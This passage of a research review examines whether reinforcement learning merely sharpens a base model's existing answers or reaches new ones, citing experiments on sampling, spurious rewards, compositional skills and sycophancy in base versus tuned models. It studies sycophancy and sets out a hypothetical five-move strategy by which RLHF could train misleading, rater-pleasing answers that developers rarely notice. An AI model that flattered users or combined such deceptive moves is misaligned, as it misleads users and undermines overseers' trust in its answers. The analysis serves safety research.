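On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 87% of GRPO's gain for the first model and 86% for the second. But sampling at a low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, which means that much of RL's apparent advantage depends on how one samples from the base model. The Phi results are weak evidence about RL in general, because this GRPO run barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse, and because Phi had already been instruction-tuned.

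Unlike GRPO, power sampling did not reduce the variety of answers. With several attempts per MATH500 problem, it solved more problems than the GRPO model, and with many attempts it matched the base model. Single-attempt accuracy can therefore improve without reducing the number of problems solved over many attempts.

Karan and Du estimate that their method generates N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of proposals per block, T the answer's length and B the block size. For their average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to sample from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster at comparable accuracy.

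### What sharpening requires of the starting model

Fine-tuning can also build sharpening into the model's parameters. Yang cites Huang and colleagues (2024), among others, for the term "sharpening". In a simple version, the model samples N answers to each prompt, a program keeps the answer the model gives the highest probability, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the kept answers. This can only work if the best answer is among the N. If that answer has probability p, it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once, which is 300 samples if p is 1% and three million if p is one in a million.

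This is a coverage condition, meaning that the starting model must already give good answers enough probability, p, on the training prompts. The average of 1/p across prompts measures how hard the condition is to meet, and a few hard prompts can dominate that average. If p is 10% on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, the average is about 10,000 instead of 10. For long answers, the condition is realistic only if p is the combined probability of all answers with the same result or behavior.

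The score used to select an answer must also rank good answers above bad ones. Power sampling uses the model's own probability as the score, so it fails wherever the model's most probable answer is wrong. In RLHF, the score is predicted approval, so training can amplify a flattering answer even if it isn't the model's most probable one.

### Random and incorrect rewards

RL can raise accuracy even when the reward has no connection to the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied what earned a reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

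| What earned a reward | Change in MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64, right or wrong | +27.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer, only on problems where it was wrong | +24.1 points |
| Chance: every answer had a 50% probability of a reward | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 points |

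A random reward can't teach mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from habits the model had before training. Shao and colleagues identified one such habit, which they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, the starting model wrote Python code and predicted its output, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%.

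Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" induced the habit directly and raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but was more accurate when it didn't. During RL, that model improved mostly by abandoning code.

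Code reasoning explains only part of the gain. If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, raising the share of code to 95.6% would have brought overall accuracy to about 59.5%, less than half of the rise seen under random rewards. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the box reward stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful habits, such as repeating less text.

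The result mostly did not hold for other model families. Random and incorrect rewards left Llama and OLMo models roughly unchanged or made them worse, while correct rewards clearly improved the OLMo models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and incorrect rewards could help a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle.

Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, even though good and bad answers are equally likely to receive them. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move during several updates on the same batch. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the updates stop pushing it up, while a token that starts at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off fewer of the upward pushes on common tokens,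 so these tokens tend to gain probability.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Individual runs were unstable and could get better or worse by chance. The February 2026 revision of their paper gives clipping as the main explanation for the gains from random rewards. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that although clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, greater predictability alone does not improve accuracy.

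Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, cites a test in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly made problems. Shao's results fit this pattern. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

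*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The experiment supports sharpening under either explanation, since the model would have memorized any solutions before RL. But if Qwen was recalling solutions, its gains are little evidence of how RL affects reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

The clipping result also matters for training on human feedback. If a model already tends to agree with users, the algorithm might strengthen that tendency even when raters' judgments are random. Shao and colleagues did not test this. The effect would favor habits that are already common, so raters would still have to prefer an occasional habit for training to strengthen it.

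### Giving a model the habits it lacks

The failure on Llama raises the question of whether RL would work better if the starting model had the right habits. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

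The team trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same RL procedure for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. The researchers then looked for four habits in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps;
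- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. As Qwen later improved, it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama rarely did either throughout training.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues primed the models by briefly fine-tuning them on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved as much under RL as Qwen had. Wrong solutions that showed the same habits worked just as well as correct ones. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%. So neither correct answers nor extra length explains the gain.

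When the researchers primed Llama with all four habits, RL strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

In another experiment, the team continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for these habits and rewritten into questions, reasoning and answers. Llama then matched Qwen's improvement under RL, while a version trained on similar text with few of the habits improved little. A modest amount of text can therefore determine what RL can later amplify.

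This is stronger evidence than a comparison between model families, because the researchers changed the habits and kept the RL procedure the same. However, it comes from small models and a single game, and 250 steps of training can't rule out that Llama would eventually have developed the habits by itself. The result also means that a model with few signs of a behavior is safe from RL amplifying it only until someone adds examples of that behavior.

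### A few decisions on hard problems

Power sampling does much worse on harder mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained with GRPO, using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems they tried. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the RL gain across three pairs of models.

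The results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues used a baseline that sampled from the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already captures some of the benefit of sharpening. They also allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens but kept 16 blocks and ten proposals per block, so each block was much longer than in the original experiment. Ten proposals may be too few to approximate the power distribution at that length. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%.

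The team then built a hybrid of the base and RL models. At every step, it compares the two models' most probable tokens. If they are the same, it samples from the base model, and if they differ, it uses the RL model's token. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Its answers were also almost as long as the RL model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's, because each token from the RL model changes the text that the base model continues.

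Some of the effect came from the first word, because the RL model usually began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Also using the base model's own most probable token at the later points of disagreement raised the score only to 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain depended on the RL model's particular choices and not just on less random sampling.

These choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. In a sample of successful answers to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed points in the base model's answers lowered accuracy to 4.5%, which suggests that the word helps only where there is something to check.

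On hard problems, RL does more than strengthen the answers that are already most probable under the base model, which limits one version of the sharpening account. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that power sampling also departs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain decision points. RL and power sampling may therefore act at similar places in an answer, but the correctness reward gives RL information about which choice to make there.

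The results are still compatible with the broader claim that RL moves probability toward answers the starting model already samples. A token that isn't the base model's most likely option may still be its second most likely. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the RL model 61.4%. Zhang and colleagues caution that their findings do not show that RL creates reasoning the base model cannot produce.

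But many small changes can add up to an answer the base model would almost never write. If a solution depends on ten decisions and the base model makes each correctly 20% of the time, it will make all ten correctly about once in ten million attempts. If getting some of the decisions right already made success more likely, RL could raise each probability separately. It would only be sharpening choices the base model already makes some of the time, but the result would be a complete solution that the base model is unlikely to produce in any practical number of samples.

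## Experiments in which training reaches answers the base model does not

Several research groups report that RL lets models solve problems that the starting policy failed in every sampled attempt. These results are the strongest evidence against the view that RL mostly reweights answers the model already samples. Some come from artificial tasks that no pretraining text could have covered, and others from longer or better-targeted training on ordinary problems.

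### Small gains at each step

As the ten-decision example suggested, RL can enable a model to reach a complete solution by making each step more reliable. The effect grows with the number of steps. The table assumes the steps succeed or fail independently.

| Steps in the solution | Success if each step is right 50% of the time | Success if each step is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 59% |
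| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 12% |

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests this argument on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models only on single operations, 12,800 in total, from four unusual algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. In one system, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base seven. Going forward "ad" and then back "ef" means 3 − 33, so the answer is back "ec", or −30.

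Before RL, the models failed some of the chained problems in all 128 attempts. After 100 training steps, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Luck cannot explain this improvement, because a problem that a model fails 128 times in a row probably has a success rate below 2.3%. Success on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, Llama and Gemma became worse at some operations they had previously done well.

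Whether this counts as sharpening depends on whether one looks at single steps or complete solutions. RL sharpened the steps, which the models already performed correctly some of the time. But it also produced complete solutions that had not appeared in 128 samples, and by the usual definition those are new answers. With more samples, they might have appeared without RL. In the paper's own example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the problem 0.24% of the time. It would probably fail in all of 128 attempts, but would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed on AIME24.

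For a chain of 20 steps, no practical number of samples taken before training would show whether the model could learn to solve the problem. Someone who tested only complete solutions at that point would wrongly conclude that it could not.

### Learning to combine steps

The multiplication above assumes that a model already knows how to put steps together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether RL could teach that skill too. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering or filtering characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16 so that no model could have learned from its pretraining text what each one does.

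In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and had it write worked solutions for single functions. They kept the correct solutions, removed the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to memorize what each function did. In the second stage, the prompts contained only function names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and the model received a reward if it predicted the right output. They trained it on combinations of functions from one set and tested it on combinations from another.

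They compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model samples answers and then trains on the correct ones.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% to 30% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on deeper combinations that the model never saw in training, from 5% to about 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four.

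The model trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. If combining functions only required getting each one right, it should have scored about 81% with two functions and 73% with three. It scored far lower, so it lacked something besides accuracy on single functions. After RL on pairs, the model made far fewer mistakes about how the functions fit together, and 55% of its remaining failures came from errors on single functions.

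The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic Countdown operations but gave it no practice at combining them. After RL on string functions, its accuracy on Countdown problems at the third difficulty level reached 35%.

The poor result for rejection fine-tuning is a problem for a simple version of the sharpening account. Rejection fine-tuning and RL both reinforce correct answers that the model samples, yet only RL produced a skill that worked on new functions. One difference is that GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which might discourage shortcuts that happen to work on a few training problems.

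Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pass@k studies missed such gains because they averaged over problems of mixed difficulty. RL can add little on problems the starting policy already solves when given many attempts. RL substantially raised pass@k on the harder combinations, where the starting policy's pass@k was near zero.

This is strong evidence that RL can extend what a model can do, but weaker evidence that the skill was entirely new. The invented names rule out memorized answers, but Llama may already have had a general habit of working through nested functions from the inside out, since its training data presumably included many examples in computer code. RL may have taught the model to apply that habit to functions it had memorized. The starting policy also sometimes succeeded with three functions, at an accuracy of 5%.

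### Where combination failed

Other researchers have found that models trained with RL combine skills less readily. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own training run on single functions failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills was not always enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improved the separate skills.

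*Select and Improve* (2026) presents a more direct conflict, using chains of small problems in finite-field arithmetic where each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts helped considerably if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the individual parts.

The exploration barrier may explain the difference. A model that has never combined two parts will almost never complete a chain of three to five, so RL has almost no successes to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues started RL on pairs, where occasional success is much more likely, and deeper combinations improved later. If this is right, the shortest combination matters most, because RL can build on it once the model sometimes completes it.

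However, *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found that RL preserved models' ability to combine steps but did not extend it to deeper combinations. In these experiments, which tested program synthesis with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the ability came from supervised fine-tuning. A handful of fine-tuning examples that allowed no shortcut was more effective than a set ten times larger that allowed shortcuts. RL can extend the ability to combine steps in some settings, but researchers do not yet know when it will.

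### Longer training

Artificial tasks make it easier to tell what a model knew before training, but we learn little from them about ordinary reasoning. NVIDIA's ProRL project tried to extend a model's abilities on more realistic problems by training for much longer than usual. As Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Up RL*, the team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to reason at length, and used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training consisted of eight successive runs and took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on the team's 32 GPUs.

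Much of the recipe was meant to keep the model from settling on a few kinds of answers too early. The team sampled at a temperature of 1.2 and let a token's probability rise by 40% before clipping took effect, instead of the 20% in the earlier example. In two of the runs, they doubled the number of answers per problem to 32.

Liu and colleagues also reset the reference policy several times, usually when progress stalled or scores fell. After each reset, the drift penalty measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In the formula for the optimum, each stage multiplies an answer's probability by exp(β × reward) before normalization. If five stages all reached their optimum with the same rewards, the combined factor would be exp(5β × reward). With β = 2 and a reward lead of 1, one stage multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 7, and five stages multiply them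 by about 22,000. Their penalty was much weaker than in this example, but they still found that it could come to dominate the training objective and slow learning until they reset the reference policy.

Average one-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Sharpening could explain these gains, but *ProRL* (2025), the project's main paper, reports that the trained model also solved some tasks on which the starting policy failed at every number of attempts tested.

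Such a result is clear evidence that training reached new answers only if the starting policy could not solve the task. Liu and colleagues note that the starting policy consistently put its puzzle answers in a box, although the instructions asked for answer tags, so it scored poorly even on simple arithmetic. A model that never uses the required format will score zero at every k, even if its answers are correct. Some of the gain on puzzles must therefore have come from learning the format, and formatting has to be ruled out before a zero on any particular puzzle counts as a missing ability. Yang later analyzed ProRL v2 and similarly attributed its physics gain mainly to the model finishing more answers.

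With this recipe, the exploration barrier persists in long runs. At each step, the team discarded problems that the model always solved or always failed, so the model could learn nothing directly from a puzzle until it had solved it at least once, perhaps thanks to practice on other puzzles. On the harder puzzle categories, the model often made no meaningful progress. Liu and colleagues suggest that it lacked the reasoning skills or background knowledge, and that it might need more fine-tuning examples before RL could help.

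### Help with problems the model always fails

Developers can also provide those first successes deliberately. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, then ran ordinary GRPO on a wider selection. They repeated this cycle three times.

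A few examples can greatly strengthen the learning signal. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight answers contain both successes and failures. If the examples raise the success rate to 5%, 34% of groups contain both.

Across five starting models, the curriculum raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The models had initially failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems they had solved before.

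Some of these counts are uncertain. The paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the model's benchmark scores imply only 53. Across the other models, the curriculum still recovered 173 of 452 unsolved problems. Some of the starting scores also look too low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. If a token limit cut off its answers, part of its improvement may have come from finishing them.

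The larger uncertainty is how much RL contributed. Cai and colleagues did not test a model that received the teacher's solutions without RL, and Yue's comparison had already shown that distillation can expand the range of problems a model solves. There were few solutions, so much of the new methods' reliability probably came from RL. But the teacher may have supplied the methods. If so, the study shows how RL can build on new information, but not that RL can discover it alone.

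Lee and colleagues provided a lighter form of help by adding hints to prompts. On one AIME 2025 problem, ordinary GRPO sampled a decisive use of the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area, only once. Their method made that approach much more common. They mainly compared one-attempt accuracy, so their results are better evidence about finding rare approaches than about solving problems that were out of reach.

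### Four situations before training

The training method alone does not determine whether a model can reach a behavior. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking which behaviors a model can produce with a realistic budget for sampling, search and training, a set they call the model's accessible support. Without a budget, almost any behavior would count as reachable, because almost every text has a probability above zero. They distinguish four regimes.

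| Regime | The behavior before training | What can make it common |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation covered by demonstrations | The model already produces it in ordinary samples | Examples or rewards that favor it |
| Reweighting of rare outputs | It appears complete, but only over many samples | A reward that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | It requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, rewards for partial progress, tools or interaction |
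| Unsupported cases | No attempt or example comes near it | New data, new tools or a different model |

Following formatting instructions usually belongs in the first row. Most of the gains from ordinary mathematical RL fit the second row, since base models also solve these problems when given many attempts. Long chains of steps belong in the third row. The puzzles on which ProRL made no progress come close to the fourth row, at least for that model and that amount of training.

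The function experiment fits Li and Liu's account less well. They expect RL to cross barriers mainly when developers combine it with search, feedback on intermediate steps or outside information. Yuan and colleagues used plain GRPO and rewarded only the final output, yet training on pairs of functions improved the model's performance on combinations of three and four. The choice of training problems was apparently enough to lower the barrier, because success on short combinations made success on longer ones more likely.

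Li and Liu propose a way to classify results and ran no experiments of their own. They acknowledge that accessible support has no single measure and depends on the model, the sampling method, the grader and the budget. Two researchers could disagree about whether a behavior belongs in the second or third row because one sampled 100 answers and the other a million. The scheme is still useful because it distinguishes a complete behavior that is rare from one whose parts are common but almost never occur together. Sampling enough complete answers can reveal the rare behavior, but may never reveal the one whose parts seldom combine.

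### Larger models and agents

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short problems with a single checkable answer. Commercial developers also train much larger models as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code, searching for information or using other tools. An agent has to coordinate many actions, and the result of each one affects what it should do next, so *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* recommends training agents on complete multi-step tasks, not only on single tool calls.

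By the step-probability argument, RL could take agents further beyond their starting policies than it takes models that answer short questions, because small improvements multiply over more steps. But an all-or-nothing reward at the end of a long task also makes early successes rarer. To tell which effect is stronger, researchers would need the starting policy, its success rate over many attempts at the training tasks, and the number of attempts used in training. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published this information for their leading models. The evidence from small models therefore cannot show how far the largest RL runs go beyond their starting policies.

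### What this means for training on human approval

When training can reach answers the base model does not, it is harder to predict which behaviors training on human feedback will amplify. A misleading answer might win a rater's approval by combining five moves: it accepts the user's mistaken premise, leaves out the main counterargument, mentions an impressive but irrelevant study, sounds certain, and puts its only caveat where few people will notice it. If the starting model makes each move independently in 20% of its answers, all five occur together about once in 3,000 answers. A developer who read 100 answers would have only a 3% chance of seeing all five in one answer. If training raised the rate of each move to 80%, all five would occur together in about a third of answers.

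Models may learn to combine moves in this way more easily from human feedback than from mathematics. A math solution with nine correct steps and one mistake usually gets no reward, but a rater can prefer an answer because of a single pleasing move. Each move could then become more common before the model had combined all five. Raters also judge whole answers, so especially effective combinations can get extra reward, much as RL on pairs rewarded combining functions.

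None of the composition experiments tested this. They used tasks whose answers a program could check, and their mixed results give no reason to expect that RL will combine every set of habits. The moves in a misleading answer may also interfere with one another, since a rater who notices the irrelevant study may start to doubt the rest. But if the starting policy already makes each move often, it is only weakly reassuring that it never produces the complete misleading strategy. Developers would also need to measure how often the model makes each move, both before and during training, because manipulation can develop gradually in models that rarely showed it at the start.

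## Whether models flatter before any feedback training

The argument's second premise is that the policy already gives flattering and misleading answers when RL begins. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that compromise accuracy or sound judgment. They have found that base models readily lean towards an answer the user suggests, but seldom abandon an answer just because the user doubts it.

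### A biography and two options

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known test. In each question, the user states a view in a short biography, then asks about that view and gives two lettered options. In one example, Mark, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), writes that he disagrees with people who think research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track. He then asks whether most of it is. The sycophantic answer is "Disagree", because it matches Mark's view. The questions cover politics, philosophy and NLP research. A model that ignored the biographies would match the user about half the time.

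Perez and colleagues gave the test to Anthropic models of several sizes after different amounts of RLHF. The large models strongly favored the user's view even before any RLHF, and RLHF did little to change this. The team found this worrying, but perhaps unsurprising because pretraining text includes many online discussions between people who share views.

### The replication on OpenAI models

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found the result strange. A base model predicts text, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares Mark's opinions, so a well-calibrated model should not strongly favor one option. In 2023, nostalgebraist ran the NLP questions on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, and a commenter later reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. In an earlier run on a few hundred questions,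 the fine-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 agreed 95% and 93% of the time.

In the discussion that followed, people proposed several explanations for the gap between the two companies' base models. One was that the two analyses used different statistics. Nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Perez's team had counted how often that answer was the more probable one. A model that gives the agreeing answer a 55% probability on every question scores 55% by the first method and 100% by the second. But when nostalgebraist recalculated the results by the second method, they barely changed. Anthropic's prompt had also ended with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist's had not. Adding those words moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%.

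Another commenter suspected that Anthropic's zero-step model was not a pure base model. In earlier work, the company had fine-tuned models before RL to behave as if their prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. That step could have taught the model to agree with users. Nostalgebraist had already asked Perez about this, and Perez answered that the paper used no such step, before RLHF or at any other point.

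Perez's answer is the best evidence available on that point, but it doesn't explain the gap, which may come from differences in the companies' pretraining data. Anthropic's result has some independent support. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, note that *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found sycophancy in Google's base PaLM models with 62 billion or more parameters.

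### Availability and tilt

This disagreement matters less to the sharpening argument than it seems to. A base model that sides with the user half the time has no bias towards flattery, but half of its samples still agree with the user. RL needs only some such samples to get started, because rewarding them can create the bias.

If a model agrees 50% of the time, about 99% of groups of eight answers contain both agreeing and disagreeing ones, so GRPO can compare the two on almost every prompt. The formula for the optimum implies that, to reach 95% agreement, β times the reward lead of the agreeing answer must be about 2.9 for a model that starts at 50%, 2.0 for one that starts at 72%, and 7.5 for one that starts at 1%. An existing tilt toward agreement lowers the required value, but starting at 50% instead of 1% lowers it much more.

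However, a model that ignored the biography and picked letters at random would also score 50%. RL would then have to teach it to find and follow the user's opinion, which is more than strengthening an existing habit. We therefore need to know whether base models respond to what the user believes.

### How base models respond to a suggested answer

Yao and colleagues tested this on 13 versions of open models from five families, each with a base model and at least one tuned version. They placed a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the odds between the model's original answer and B. They call this shift the push. The model changes its answer to B only if the push exceeds the original answer's initial lead over B.

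Every base model moved towards the suggested option, and each responded more to some sources than to others, in largely the same order as its tuned versions. But much of the effect came from merely mentioning the option's letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the user's opinion moved base models about one logit further than a bare mention did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This difference is modest, but it means RL would not have to teach these models from scratch to follow the user's view.

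Measurements inside a model are consistent with this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The ten early heads with the strongest effect on agreement in the tuned model averaged 0.116 on the paper's scale in that model and 0.051 in the base model. Tuning therefore appears to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

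Base models can give in to pressure more often than tuned ones. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on factual questions with one true and one false option. They kept only questions on which the model preferred the true answer, then added pressure towards the false one. On the same questions, base models switched 23.3% of the time and their tuned versions 16.3%. The tuned version was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer.

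Tuned models switched less mainly because they already preferred the true answer more strongly. Once De Marez and colleagues adjusted for each model's typical spread of preferences, they found no clear difference in how far pressure moved the two kinds of model. Across all models, 17% of answers changed when the user was very unsure of the false answer, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when the user was an expert. Fewer than 1% changed when the prompt gave only the user's identity, such as a child or a professor, and suggested no answer.

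*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports the opposite, that base models generally yield to cues much less. Its cues included mislabeled examples and invented earlier assistant replies as well as casual hints, so the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. Neither result shows that base models are incapable of agreeing. A low rate of switching answers can also reflect strong initial preferences, which vary with the model and the question.

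### When the user objects

Base models look less sycophantic when the user objects after they have answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. They could test three base models this way. For each model, they sorted the questions into fifths by how strongly it had first favored its answer. The base models abandoned at most 20% of their answers in almost every fifth, and close to none in the most certain fifth. The released models abandoned more than half of their answers in the least certain fifth and between 6% and 52% in the most certain.

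Yao and colleagues conclude that tuning adds this behavior rather than merely amplifying something base models already do. This is the clearest evidence here against the second premise for base models. But they count only changes in the most probable letter. If an objection raised the probability of a wrong answer from 5% to 30% and another answer remained most probable, the count would show no change, although sampling would produce the wrong answer 30% of the time. The test shows that base models have little tendency to give in, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so when sampled.

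The wording of the objection also matters. When the user's reply named a different answer, the base version of Llama-3.1 switched to it on about half the questions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), where every objection named an answer, three base models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of exchanges, compared with 51% to 61% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Base models apparently switch to an answer the user suggests much more readily than they abandon their own when the user suggests none.

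Results from longer conversations are also mixed. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the base version of Qwen-2.5-72B resisted a user's unethical views for an average of 1.77 turns out of five, and the tuned version for 1.32. When users instead built a false assumption into their questions, there was no clear difference between base and tuned models. In debates, base models tended to repeat the same output from the second turn to the fifth, so some of their apparent firmness may just be repetition.

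### What counts as a base model

A dispute similar to the one over Anthropic's zero-step model arises with newer models, because developers now often add instructions and example answers to the later stages of pretraining. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints, or saved versions. They showed each checkpoint a short moral dilemma with a verdict already written in the assistant's name, then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model reversed its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

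For OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just as instruction data entered the training mix. The developers still call the result a base model. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way at its earliest available checkpoint, while Apertus 8B seldom did until supervised fine-tuning. In most lineages the behavior appeared before post-training, and post-training then raised or lowered it by a median of 11 points.

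Huang and Cai also found that a base model's behavior does little to predict which questions will make the released model give in. Most of that pattern formed during the model's own post-training. Sampling a model before post-training is therefore less useful for finding out what feedback might amplify. It can show that the model sometimes gives in, but developers would have to test again after post-training to learn which questions cause it.

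### Flattery in written advice

Choosing a letter is very different from writing a flattering reply, so Yang and colleagues also gave models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply emotionally validated the user. The table compares these results with the same models' scores on the Perez test. The figures in brackets count only the base models' coherent and relevant replies.

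| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Validates the user in written advice | SmolLM3 3B | 22.0% (36.9%) | 80.0% | 74.1% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 26.4% (47.1%) | 83.9% | 88.7% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 29.9% (43.9%) | 64.9% | 60.7% |

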